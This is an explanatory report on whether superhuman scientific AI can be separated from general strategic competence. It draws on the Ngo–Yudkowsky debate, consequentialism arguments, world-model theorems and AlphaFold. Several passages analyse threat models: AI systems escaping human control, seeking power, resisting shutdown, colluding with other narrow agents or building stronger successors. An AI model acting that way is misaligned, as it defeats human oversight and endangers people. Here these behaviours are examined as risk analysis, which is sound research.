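# Can superhuman scientific capability be separated from general strategic competence?

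## The question and the terms it depends on

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform every human expert at a scientific task and be unable to do anything else. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks better than any biologist can, but it cannot schedule an experiment to test the prediction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) groups it with chess programs and systems that detect cancer in medical images. These systems all outperform people in their domains but probably lack the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

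Claude Fable 5.2, a language model that Anthropic released in November 2026, is a different sort of system, one that works well both in number theory and in other fields. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 AI agents, all running an early version of the model, that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. (The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.) According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model also helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

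Some systems with scientific skill can also carry out long projects of many other kinds, and some cannot. It is unclear which pattern will hold as the science gets harder. A system might surpass people at the most difficult research and still be unable to plan effectively in the wider world, or research at that level might require broad planning ability and a broad understanding of how the world works. Researchers also disagree about whether hard science requires a system to have goals.

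The answer matters because the most worrying AI systems would combine scientific ability with other abilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) attributes the danger to systems that outperform the best people at powerful tasks such as research or hacking, make and execute plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. If scientific ability can be separated from the rest, society could have much of the benefit, such as new drugs and materials, without building anything able to outmanoeuvre it. Bengio and colleagues think a superhuman system in a well-chosen domain, one that excludes persuasion and hacking, could not escape control by itself. They add that several narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that a narrow system might find a way to build a more capable successor. People could also misuse a system that has no goals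 of its own. But if the abilities cannot be separated, any limit on strategic ability also limits science. Society would then give up more scientific benefit through *capability restriction*, which means deliberately building or permitting AI that lacks some abilities, in order to limit its danger.

### What the words mean

A system is *domain-superhuman* if it is better than the best human experts at one defined kind of task. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was domain-superhuman. ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, could translate, give advice and write code, but it was not domain-superhuman because specialists did each of those jobs better. The term is close to philosopher Nick Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) illustrates with Deep Blue and with AlphaZero, a Google program for Go, chess and shogi. However,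 Bostrom's term covers only systems that have no use outside their domain, while a domain-superhuman system may or may not have other abilities. The definition leaves this open because requiring narrowness would settle the report's question by definition.

Much depends on what counts as a "defined kind of task". Predicting a protein's shape counts, but "doing biology" does not, since a biologist must also decide which proteins are worth studying. A *checkable task* is one whose result someone can easily and reliably mark right or wrong. Formal proofs are the clearest example, because a computer can verify every step. A proposal for which theorem to attack next can't be checked this way. An *open-ended task* includes judging what is worth doing and when it is done. Running a research programme is open-ended, but filling a gap in somebody else's proof is not.

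*General strategic competence* is the ability to achieve varied goals over long periods in an open world that contains other actors. A person who founds a company, staffs it and keeps it in business against competitors has this ability. A chess engine lacks it, even though it plans many moves ahead against an opponent, because its goal never varies, its opponent can only move pieces and the game soon ends.

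A self-driving taxi comes closer to general strategic competence than AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI systems on autonomy, effect on their environment, complexity of goals and generality, and they place a Waymo car above AlphaGo on all four. Yet the car pursues only one sort of goal, and only for the length of a trip. Carlsmith has a sharper test for part of this competence, which he calls "strategic awareness". To pass, a system must be able to work out, about as well as people can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it must use that understanding when it plans. AlphaGo fails because it models only the Go board, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too.

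Strategic competence is also hard to measure. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that an open world offers few ready benchmarks and that people argue more about the ones that exist. A low score for strategy is therefore weaker evidence of low ability than a low score for protein prediction.

*Agency* means choosing actions for their expected outcomes. It is a matter of degree, and the field has no agreed definition, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges. Chai and Railton break it into seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, having goals, learning from surprises and working without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of these to a small degree, so they count it as a low-level agent. AlphaFold only makes predictions, so it is not an agent. Agency does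 not require consciousness. However, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) does require a system that acts towards an objective to have some model of how its actions lead to outcomes.

*Planning* means comparing sequences of actions by their predicted results before acting. AlphaGo does this, but a thermostat doesn't, nor does a person who pulls a hand off a hot stove. A system can plan with hardly any agency. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one, but someone else does the driving. A language model can write a good business plan without planning in this sense. Carlsmith excludes systems that only generate plans, unless they do so to choose outputs that serve their own objectives. The exclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a person or another program could carry out the plan.

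A *world model* is an internal model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A *domain model* is a predictive model of one slice of nature, such as how proteins fold, and contains nothing about the wider world. Researchers use "world model" loosely, as Zhu (2026) complains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, which offers two ways to define the term more precisely.

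One is to ask whether actions appear in the model. A model that supports planning estimates, in simplified notation,

p(next state | current state, action),

the probability of each possible next state given the present state and what the agent does. Remove the action and the model can still forecast, but it cannot compare the results of different choices. The other is breadth. The word "world" implies knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks, where a weather model describes a single system for a single purpose. A household robot's model of what happens to cups, doors and people when its arm moves is a world model. The weather model is a domain model. Large language models learn from text full of events, actions and consequences, and in Zhu's view they may pick up a model of the world implicitly. A language model does not become a domain model because a chemist asks it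 only about chemistry.

The last three terms describe how people build and use these systems. A *specialised system*, such as AlphaFold, is built and trained for a single scientific domain. A *general-purpose model*, such as Claude, is a large model that is trained on broad data and serves many kinds of task. A *scaffold* is an ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly, gives it tools and carries out its choices. It does not include the model's learned parameters.

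Readers can easily credit a model with work that its scaffold did. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September, after 11 days of largely autonomous work. Martin and colleagues report that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A purpose-built platform solved this by recording which statements depended on which and which were ready for work. In November the larger team organised its work without such a platform, using general tools that included a shared database where the agents claimed tasks and left notes.

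### Three claims inside "can be separated"

*Separation in principle* means that a system could have the scientific capability without the strategic competence. One working example is enough to prove this for a given capability, as AlphaFold does for predicting protein structure. AlphaFold doesn't prove it for much broader capabilities, such as running a whole field of biology.

*Separation in training* is the claim that training a system hard for the scientific capability does not also produce the strategic competence. Researchers disagree about whether systems learn better from breadth or from focus. Bengio and colleagues argue that the leading systems are generalists because exposure to many subjects lets a system reason by analogy between them and may give it skills that nobody trained. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that although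 developers need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system as computing power grows, the system still benefits from concentrating on proteins. Both can be right, because the case for focus is strongest where somebody has already defined the task and weaker for research that draws on several fields at once.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a way that separation in principle could hold regardless of what is true about training. A generalist system without agency could write training data for a narrow one. The narrow system would lack strategic competence, but someone would first have to build the generalist.

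*Separation under competition* means that a system kept separate stays about as useful as unrestricted ones. This can fail even where separation in principle holds. For example, two laboratories might both search for drugs. The first uses a specialised system that only ranks molecules, while people choose the disease, order the chemicals, interpret the results and decide what to try next. If the people's work takes half of the total time, even instant ranking can at most double the laboratory's pace. (In general, if people account for a fraction h of the time, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h.) The second laboratory gives the whole programme to an unrestricted system, which removes that limit. The ranking system has no strategic competence, so separation in principle holds, but the laboratory using it falls behind.

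Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes this argument about financial trading, where if a person causes half of the delay, a faster program can at most double the overall speed. The essay also uses the history of "advanced chess", in which people and engines play as teams, to argue that the human partner's value can shrink. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later, people picked among moves that the engine suggested, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games. Chess suits this argument well because games are fast and their results are clear. A laboratory that must wait three weeks for cells to grow gains less from removing its staff.

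If separation in principle fails for some capability, the other two of the three claims also fail for it, because there is no separate system to train or sell. Even if separation is possible in principle, either of the other two claims could still be false.

### Six questions for every case

A headline such as "AI proves theorem" omits most of what one needs to judge whether the result required strategic competence. A single scale of agency would not help much. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 language model) with tools, although Claude can affect far more and handles many more kinds of task. Six questions bring out the differences, and the table gives the answers for AlphaGo and the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

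| Question | AlphaGo | The Fermat team |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | Its developers | Anthropic's researchers |
| How is success checked? | The rules of Go decide who won | A computer checks every step of the proof |
| What does the system model? | Positions on a Go board | Mathematics and code, plus whatever else the model learned from broad data |
| Over which actions, and how far ahead, does it search? | Legal moves, judged by the chance of winning that game | Proof steps, file edits and ways to divide the work, in a run of 28.7 hours |
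| What can it affect? | The game | Files, a shared code repository and a shared database, with no internet access |
| What did people supply? | The rules, records of professional games, and staff to start and end each match | 60 statements to prove, the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 proved lemmas (smaller results), a library of formal mathematics, and the roles of one lead and 999 helpers |

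The two cases are nearly alike in the first two rows. People set both problems, and success was judged by a check that persuasion could not influence, so neither result is evidence about choosing a problem or working without a clear standard of success. In the last row, the Fermat team had no researcher steering it, but it began with lemmas from the September proof and a list of milestones, so it was far from starting from scratch.

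The most important difference here is between the third and fourth rows. AlphaGo has an opponent but a very small world. The Fermat team had a much broader model to draw on and a long project to organise, but its agents all worked through the same list and nobody was trying to stop them.

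## The argument that hard science requires general pursuit of goals

The main argument against separation is that science and strategy use the same skill. Finding a proof, designing an experiment and outwitting a competitor all require searching for actions that lead to a wanted result. If AI systems learn to do this kind of search in general, training them intensively on science could also make them good at strategy.

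Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated this in online chats in September 2021. In a note at the top of the published transcript, Yudkowsky asks people not to summarise the debate by picking out his "main" argument, because what he argues depends on what the other person doubts. His points are therefore best read as replies to Ngo's particular doubts.

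### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine developers training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps alongside a second system that learns to set it problems. Ngo thought the prover could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals about the real world. He saw OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks but wasn't very agentic.

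Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem proving requires will overestimate how separate mental abilities are. Humans prove theorems with reasoning that their ancestors used for chipping stone handaxes and dealing with each other. If people can apply that reasoning to mathematics, an AI might be able to apply its mathematical reasoning to toolmaking and manipulation. He also thought GPT-3 was a poor guide, because it relied on a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns.

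He compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. A developer could perhaps train a system to refuse to drive blue cars. But leaving blue cars out of the training wouldn't make a system superb at driving red cars and bad at driving blue ones, because the two skills are nearly identical. A system trained that way might never drive a blue car, but it would be very close to being able to.

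This is an argument against separation in training, and it leaves open whether separation is possible in principle. Yudkowsky said that much of his concern was about what developers would build first, using methods like the current ones. Three days later he gave a reason to expect the overlap. Some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. A training process that searches for something able to solve them all will probably find one set of overlapping patterns before it finds a separate solution to each, and those patterns will also work on other problems.

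The car comparison assumes the point in dispute, because paint makes no difference to driving, whereas science and strategy might differ a great deal. Ngo pointed out that people can also make the opposite mistake, because they tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how those abilities work. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would expect any creature that could see to hear as well. Neither man had a way to measure which error was larger.

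Ngo's positive case rested on how humans and AIs acquire their abilities. Human ancestors had to survive all day in a dangerous world, and evolution did very little to adapt their brains to science. Running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods, and an AI that never needed these in training might not develop them. Ngo imagined a system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be excellent at finding patterns in the data but fail to keep its task in memory if someone ran it for a month.

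Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, the developers trained the model to attend to about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and it then worked with about 4,000. Ngo did not find this tenfold increase surprising. Handling longer text is very different from running a company, but the example shows that a system in use may exceed the limits of its training tasks.

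### The exception for a shallow prover

Yudkowsky allowed one exception. He thought a "shallow" mind might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers that satisfy a + b = c. Such a mind would learn a great many fairly simple proof patterns by practising against itself. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its wide memory and very deep search would make up for that. He wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence didn't rule it out.

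In this design, a learned component recognises promising patterns and an outer program, like the one in AlphaZero, directs the search. Yudkowsky thought that the outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so a superhuman prover without agency could be much easier to build than other superhuman systems. AlphaProof, a later Google DeepMind program for formal mathematics, has a broadly similar structure. But Ngo was imagining a more ambitious system, one that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but perhaps understood nothing else, and Yudkowsky's exception doesn't cover that.

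The exception also doesn't extend easily to the rest of science. When Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why, Ngo suggested that a computer can check a formal proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added two more. The first is that a scientific system has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. The second is that many kinds of science involve designing experiments, which is a form of planning because it means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish one hypothesis from another.

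These differences suggest that formal proof would be the easiest kind of work to separate from general strategic competence, because it requires neither a model of the physical world nor any action in it. Analysing data from a particle collider that the system neither built nor ran would come next, since it requires such a model but no action. Yudkowsky called this kind of work more dangerous than mathematics but "maybe less dangerous than active science", in which the system also chooses the experiments.

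Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a system can have just a little of the ability to plan effects on the world. Ngo thought it could, and that good science requires much less of this ability than being a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the machinery behind it. Asking the 16th century for a single mRNA vaccine, he argued, would be asking for nearly as much as asking for millions, because almost all of the difficulty is in becoming able to make the first one. Whether planning works the same way is an empirical question. A chess engine plans well within one very limited domain, which suggests that at least some planning machinery comes in small pieces.

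Later that month, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* listed AI's successes in chess, Go, two video games and protein folding, each of which had needed less general intelligence than people expected. Ngo expected the pattern to continue through superhuman theorem proving, programming and many types of scientific research. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became catastrophically dangerous. (AI systems proved it in November 2026.) But he did not accept the same idea for designing molecular machines that could be built by factories made by proteins, which he considered a different order of problem. The two were therefore closer on pure mathematics than the car comparison suggests, and disagreed mostly about science that changes the physical world.

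Ngo also asked whether a system could write excellent plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from the search for plans that work, and that having people carry out such a plan makes little difference. Ngo then proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations, and Yudkowsky accepted that this would be noticeably less dangerous. But someone could give it the real situation as its hypothetical, and it would then plan for the real world without any internal change. This objection bears on proposals such as Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting, and it resembles Gwern Branwen's argument that people will turn useful tools into agents.

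### From hard tasks to goals

Yudkowsky said several times that he had trouble explaining what science and strategy have in common. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, try to derive the connection from the nature of the work. Both were at MIRI, though they speak only for themselves. Their argument has five steps:

1. Large-scale novel science has a vast search space. It takes many actions, and only a tiny share of the possible sequences succeed.
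2. People can specify such a project only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance.
3. Whoever does the project will meet obstacles that are new and very different from each other.
4. No system can store a strategy for every such obstacle beforehand.
5. A system that succeeds must therefore work out strategies as it goes, by looking for whatever leads to the wanted outcome.

Barnett and Gillen are concerned with very large projects, such as curing cancer. They compare this to the development of quantum mechanics and to the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. A developer could tell an AI to find a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but could not list the steps. This is like asking a cook for a cake and leaving them to work out how to make it, rather than giving them exact instructions.

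The fourth step has two versions. In the first, working out every strategy in advance would take an enormous amount of computation, most of it spent on obstacles that never arise, so it is more efficient to wait and see which ones do. In the second, a system with a fixed stock of strategies has none to use against a completely new kind of obstacle, while a system that stores the intended outcome can study the obstacle and look for a way around it.

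Barnett and Gillen call the resulting behaviour approximately "consequentialist", meaning that one can describe it well as choosing actions to bring about outcomes. They make the idea more precise with *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *a* stand for the system's early actions, *s* for the relevant facts about the world some time later, and *g* for whether the system achieved its goal. A consequentialist goal has the property

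MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε,

where ε is a number close to zero. In words, an observer who already knows how things turned out learns almost nothing more about the system's success by also finding out what it did.

Suppose a cook's goal is to have a good cake on the table at six o'clock. Anyone who sees the table at six knows whether the cook succeeded, so a record of the cook's actions adds 0 bits of information. Now suppose the goal is to follow a recipe exactly, and the finished cake leaves an observer thinking it equally likely that the cook did or didn't. A full record of the cook's actions would settle the matter, which adds 1 bit. This second goal is a constraint on behaviour. Barnett and Gillen define constraints the other way round, as

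MI(s; c | a, e) ≤ ε,

where *c* is whether the system kept to the constraint and *e* is the early states of the world. Once the observer knows what the system did and in what circumstances, the eventual outcome adds almost nothing.

Most real tasks combine the two. In chess, for example, a player wants checkmate but must reach it by legal moves. Barnett and Gillen claim only that a capable system must cope with enough surprises to finish its project, not that it would pursue its goals perfectly or by any means necessary. A walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from being knocked over, and a research system could similarly cope with some surprises and fail at others.

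### How well the steps hold up

Barnett and Gillen's benchmark, a 30-fold speed-up of human research, excludes a lot of science. At that speed-up, AI would do about 97% of the work. A system that made biologists three times as productive would be very valuable but fall far short of the benchmark. They accept that AIs can do some useful work safely, such as writing fairly simple code, but they don't think such systems could speed up research dramatically.

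People can specify a cure for cancer only by its outcome, but they can often divide a project into parts and set a different standard for each. For instance, a developer can judge a protein-structure predictor by its accuracy on structures that laboratories have already measured, so the predictor needs no representation of the cure. But somebody still has to decide which parts are worth doing and fit them together. If people do this, they may limit how fast the project moves, and if an AI does it, the AI must again work from the outcome.

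The claim about diverse obstacles is much stronger for some projects than for others. Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem alongside the Manhattan Project. The obstacles to a proof can be new and very difficult, but they are all mathematical. Designing a fusion rocket, another of their examples, takes bargaining as well as physics, because the designer has to test the steel and then perhaps renegotiate with the supplier or find a new one. They point out that a mathematical AI may also need to explain complicated results to people, possibly by inventing new concepts. This is a fair point about mathematics as a profession, but a computer can check a formal proof that nobody understands.

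The step about stored strategies is convincing if "stored" means a complete list of answers, but learned systems aren't limited to such lists. Ngo argues that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly. A system partway along that spectrum might handle many new obstacles in chemistry and very few elsewhere. Barnett and Gillen similarly say that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could look consequentialist on tasks that resembled its training, but that this often broke down when it met new obstacles.

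The argument is weakest after the five steps, where it moves from pursuing scientific outcomes to general strategic competence. Barnett and Gillen argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred obstacles while pursuing a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same kind. That is reasonable, but it depends on what counts as the same kind. Dealing with a hundred failed chemical reactions prepares an AI well for the next failed reaction, but poorly for a rival who is actively looking for its weaknesses. Barnett and Gillen themselves note that an opponent will seek out the strategies an agent has least experience with. They also expect that a system which has generalised across many engineering subtasks will "probably continue to generalize", which may be true, but their premises don't establish it.

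The problem is clearer in closed domains such as chess. Winning at chess fits the definition of a consequentialist goal, since the final position shows who won. A chess engine pursues that goal very effectively, yet it doesn't try to stop people from switching it off, because it considers only moves on a board. Developers might similarly be able to train a scientific AI to produce results with high scientific merit without choosing its outputs based on their effects on the world.

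Someone could accept this and still doubt that developers could keep a capable scientific system inside such a domain. Research requires facts that the system doesn't have. The system might need to read the manual for an instrument, measure a physical constant, or learn skills that nobody had when it was trained. Even a system whose only goal is to finish a calculation has a reason to seek more computing power, which comes from computers in the real world. This objection is strong for a system that runs a laboratory, but weaker for a prover that receives only formal statements and has no representation of computers or people. A general-purpose model that proves theorems is a harder case, because it has already learned about computers and people from its training data.

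### Comparative advantage

Separation can be partial. An AI with general abilities could still be far better at science than at gaining power, which would give it a *comparative advantage* in science over people. Humans are relatively better at gaining power. Our species took over the planet long before anyone could have stated the Riemann hypothesis, although human intelligence turned out to be general enough for mathematics.

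This fits what Ngo said about evolution in the 2021 exchange. If evolution did little to prepare human brains for science, then it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches the most capable humans at taking power. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but replied that Ngo would still overestimate how far developers could push scientific ability before the ability to take power also emerged.

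Ngo's later write-up adds an argument based on chimpanzees. Because their brains are very similar to ours and the two species separated fairly recently, Ngo doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. Ngo thinks it more likely that chimpanzees have a good deal of general intelligence but did not evolve to use it for technology. Training could similarly direct an AI's intelligence toward science and away from strategy. Beth Barnes, another participant, objected that predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science do. Her objection is serious because scientists and people who want power both have to predict what an intervention will do.

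Comparative advantage also doesn't measure absolute ability. Suppose an AI does research 100 times as well as the best human team, on some suitable measure, and manages a company half as well as a competent executive. If both abilities improve tenfold, its comparative advantage in science stays the same, but it now manages companies five times as well as the executive. A lopsided system can therefore become dangerous by improving at everything. It would be more useful to know how much strategic competence the first system able to do a given piece of science would have, since that could be low even if later systems are good at both.

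### Broad competence requires a world model

The arguments so far rely on analogies and on judgements about what research is like. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof of a related claim, that an agent which can reach a sufficiently varied set of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. Goals are built from simple requirements, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or at some later time. A goal can require several of these in order, and the number in its longest sequence is its *depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. For example,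 a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent takes in a goal and the history so far, and picks an action. Richens and colleagues call it a *bounded goal-conditioned agent* if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

The failure rate δ lies between 0 and 1. If the best possible agent would achieve some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition concerns only performance and doesn't require the agent to plan, be rational or have any particular design.

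Theorem 1 then puts a limit on how wrong the agent's implicit model can be. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. For any depth n above 1,

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent performs perfectly (δ = 0) on goals up to depth 51, the fraction is (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 50 = 0.01. Its square root is 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At depth 201, the error is at most 0.05. If the agent handles depth 51 but has a failure rate of 0.5, the maximum error is about 0.14.

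In the proof, the agent faces choices that amount to bets. For example, a laboratory robot will attempt the same pipetting action 50 times. An observer asks it to achieve either more than k successes or at most k, and its first move reveals which it is aiming for. A competent agent aims for more than k when k is small and at most k when k is large. If the robot switches at around k = 25, the observer can infer that the action succeeds about half the time, without access to the robot's internal workings.

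The theorem's guarantee has an important gap for rare events. If P = 0.01 and the agent is perfect at depth 51, the error can be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability itself. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. A scientific agent might therefore model the ordinary behaviour of its equipment well and know nothing about an unusual failure.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers still recovered a model of the environment with low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The environment is tiny compared with a real laboratory, but the experiment suggests that the result doesn't depend on uniformly good performance.

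Theorem 2 covers *myopic* agents, which care only about the next step. An agent can be optimal at all such goals even though its choices don't narrow down any of the probabilities. To choose between two actions, it needs to know only which is likelier to work, so it will make the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. A system that does one step at a time for people, who decide what comes next, may therefore not need a world model, though it might still have one.

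Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions behind Theorem 1. The agent may choose its actions partly at random and may be unable to see exactly which state it is in. The failure rate must be below 0.5, and the guarantee is somewhat looser. For a perfect agent, P = 0.5 and goals of depth 101, the maximum error is about 0.11, compared with 0.07 under the original theorem. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough for agents that don't act at random.

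It is unclear how much of the extension to hidden states applies to real research, which has deadlines and in which scientists can judge success only by what they observe. Cifuentes defines success by the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent could observe, the agent might not need to know the true probabilities. After the first move, the best policy for the goals in the proof is to act at random until the right states come up, which works because there is no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes notes that a time penalty might make the result false.

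Both papers use "world" for whatever environment the agent works in, so the theorem guarantees a broad world model only for an agent that is competent across a broad world. An agent that runs a robotic chemistry bench must have a model of what its actions do at the bench, but that model need not include the people who pay for the chemicals. Richens and colleagues add that learning to act well across the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it. This somewhat supports separation, since a small, regular domain is much easier to learn than the real world.

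The theorem also shows only that broad competence requires a world model. It doesn't show that a system with a world model has goals, or that excellent science produces broad competence. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An accurate model would still be very useful to anyone building an agent, because a planning program could use it to pursue any clearly defined objective. To reach Yudkowsky's conclusion from the theorem, one would have to show that hard science itself requires success at many varied, long-term goals in the open world. Running a cancer research programme plausibly does, but it isn't obvious that finding a formal proof does.

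## Protein structure prediction with AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the clearest existing case of superhuman scientific capability without general strategic competence. It also raises the question of how well a system must understand even its own domain to make accurate predictions about it.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence is easy, but measuring its shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 100,000 proteins had measured structures, out of billions of known sequences.

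In nature a protein settles into a low-energy shape, so a program could in theory calculate the energy of each possible shape and pick the lowest. Roney and Ovchinnikov describe two obstacles to this in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022). It is hard to write an energy formula that is both accurate and quick to compute, and even with a perfect formula, the program would have an enormous number of shapes to search. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

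Evolutionary evidence makes it possible to avoid the search. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one tends to favour a matching mutation in the other. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close in space, even if they are far apart along the chain.

### From sequence to structure

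AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, starts from a protein's amino-acid sequence. Standard search programs find related sequences in large databases and line them up in a table called a *multiple sequence alignment*, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. They can also add the measured structures of up to four related proteins as templates.

The network then works on two arrays of numbers. One represents the alignment, and the other, the *pair representation*, has an entry for every pair of positions in the protein, recording what the network has inferred about their relative placement. Both arrays are updated by 48 processing blocks in sequence. In each block, the alignment supplies evidence about pairs (for example, that positions 12 and 80 mutate together), and the pair representation influences which parts of the alignment the network uses next.

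The pair entries have to describe a single three-dimensional object, and distances in space obey the triangle inequality:

d(i, k) ≤ d(i, j) + d(j, k).

If position 12 is 5 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) from position 80, and position 80 is 6 Å from position 95, then positions 12 and 95 can't be more than 11 Å apart. The developers built this idea into the network by arranging its updates in triangles, so that its estimates for two sides help correct the third.

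Next, the *structure module* produces coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and repeatedly moves and turns them. The pieces can temporarily break the chain, so the module can correct one region without rearranging everything attached to it. The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, a step called *recycling*.

Jumper and colleagues read out an intermediate structure from every block on each of four passes, 192 in total. For one protein, LmrP, the network found the right structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging the parts through nearly all of its layers.

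AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurate that part of the prediction is. Across 10,795 protein chains, a chain's average score had a correlation of 0.76 with its true accuracy.

In training, the network adjusted its parameters to reduce an error, which in simplified form is

error = average over all i and k of min(‖x_ik − y_ik‖, c).

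Here x_ik is the predicted position of atom i in amino acid k's frame of reference, y_ik is the measured position in the same frame, and c caps how much any one distance can count. The formula compares only the predicted and measured structures, so training never rewarded AlphaFold for having an effect on anyone.

### CASP and the current state of prediction

Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has asked research groups to predict the structures of proteins from their sequences before the experimental results become public. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 Å. This measure excludes the worst-placed 5% of each protein. AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 newer chains that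 had no close relative in the training data.

Predictions for single proteins have little room left for improvement. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that the field as a whole predicted the overall fold of every target correctly in the 2024 CASP round. Groups of proteins that bind to each other are much harder to predict. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, found that more than 30% of the targets in that category were very difficult, especially antibodies bound to their antigens, and that each team predicted only about a quarter of the difficult ones correctly.

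AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, report that it places about 81% of small molecules within 2 Å of the correct position on a standard benchmark, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. But Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it only slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein complexes, and the difference disappeared when researchers ran AlphaFold 2 many times and chose among the results.

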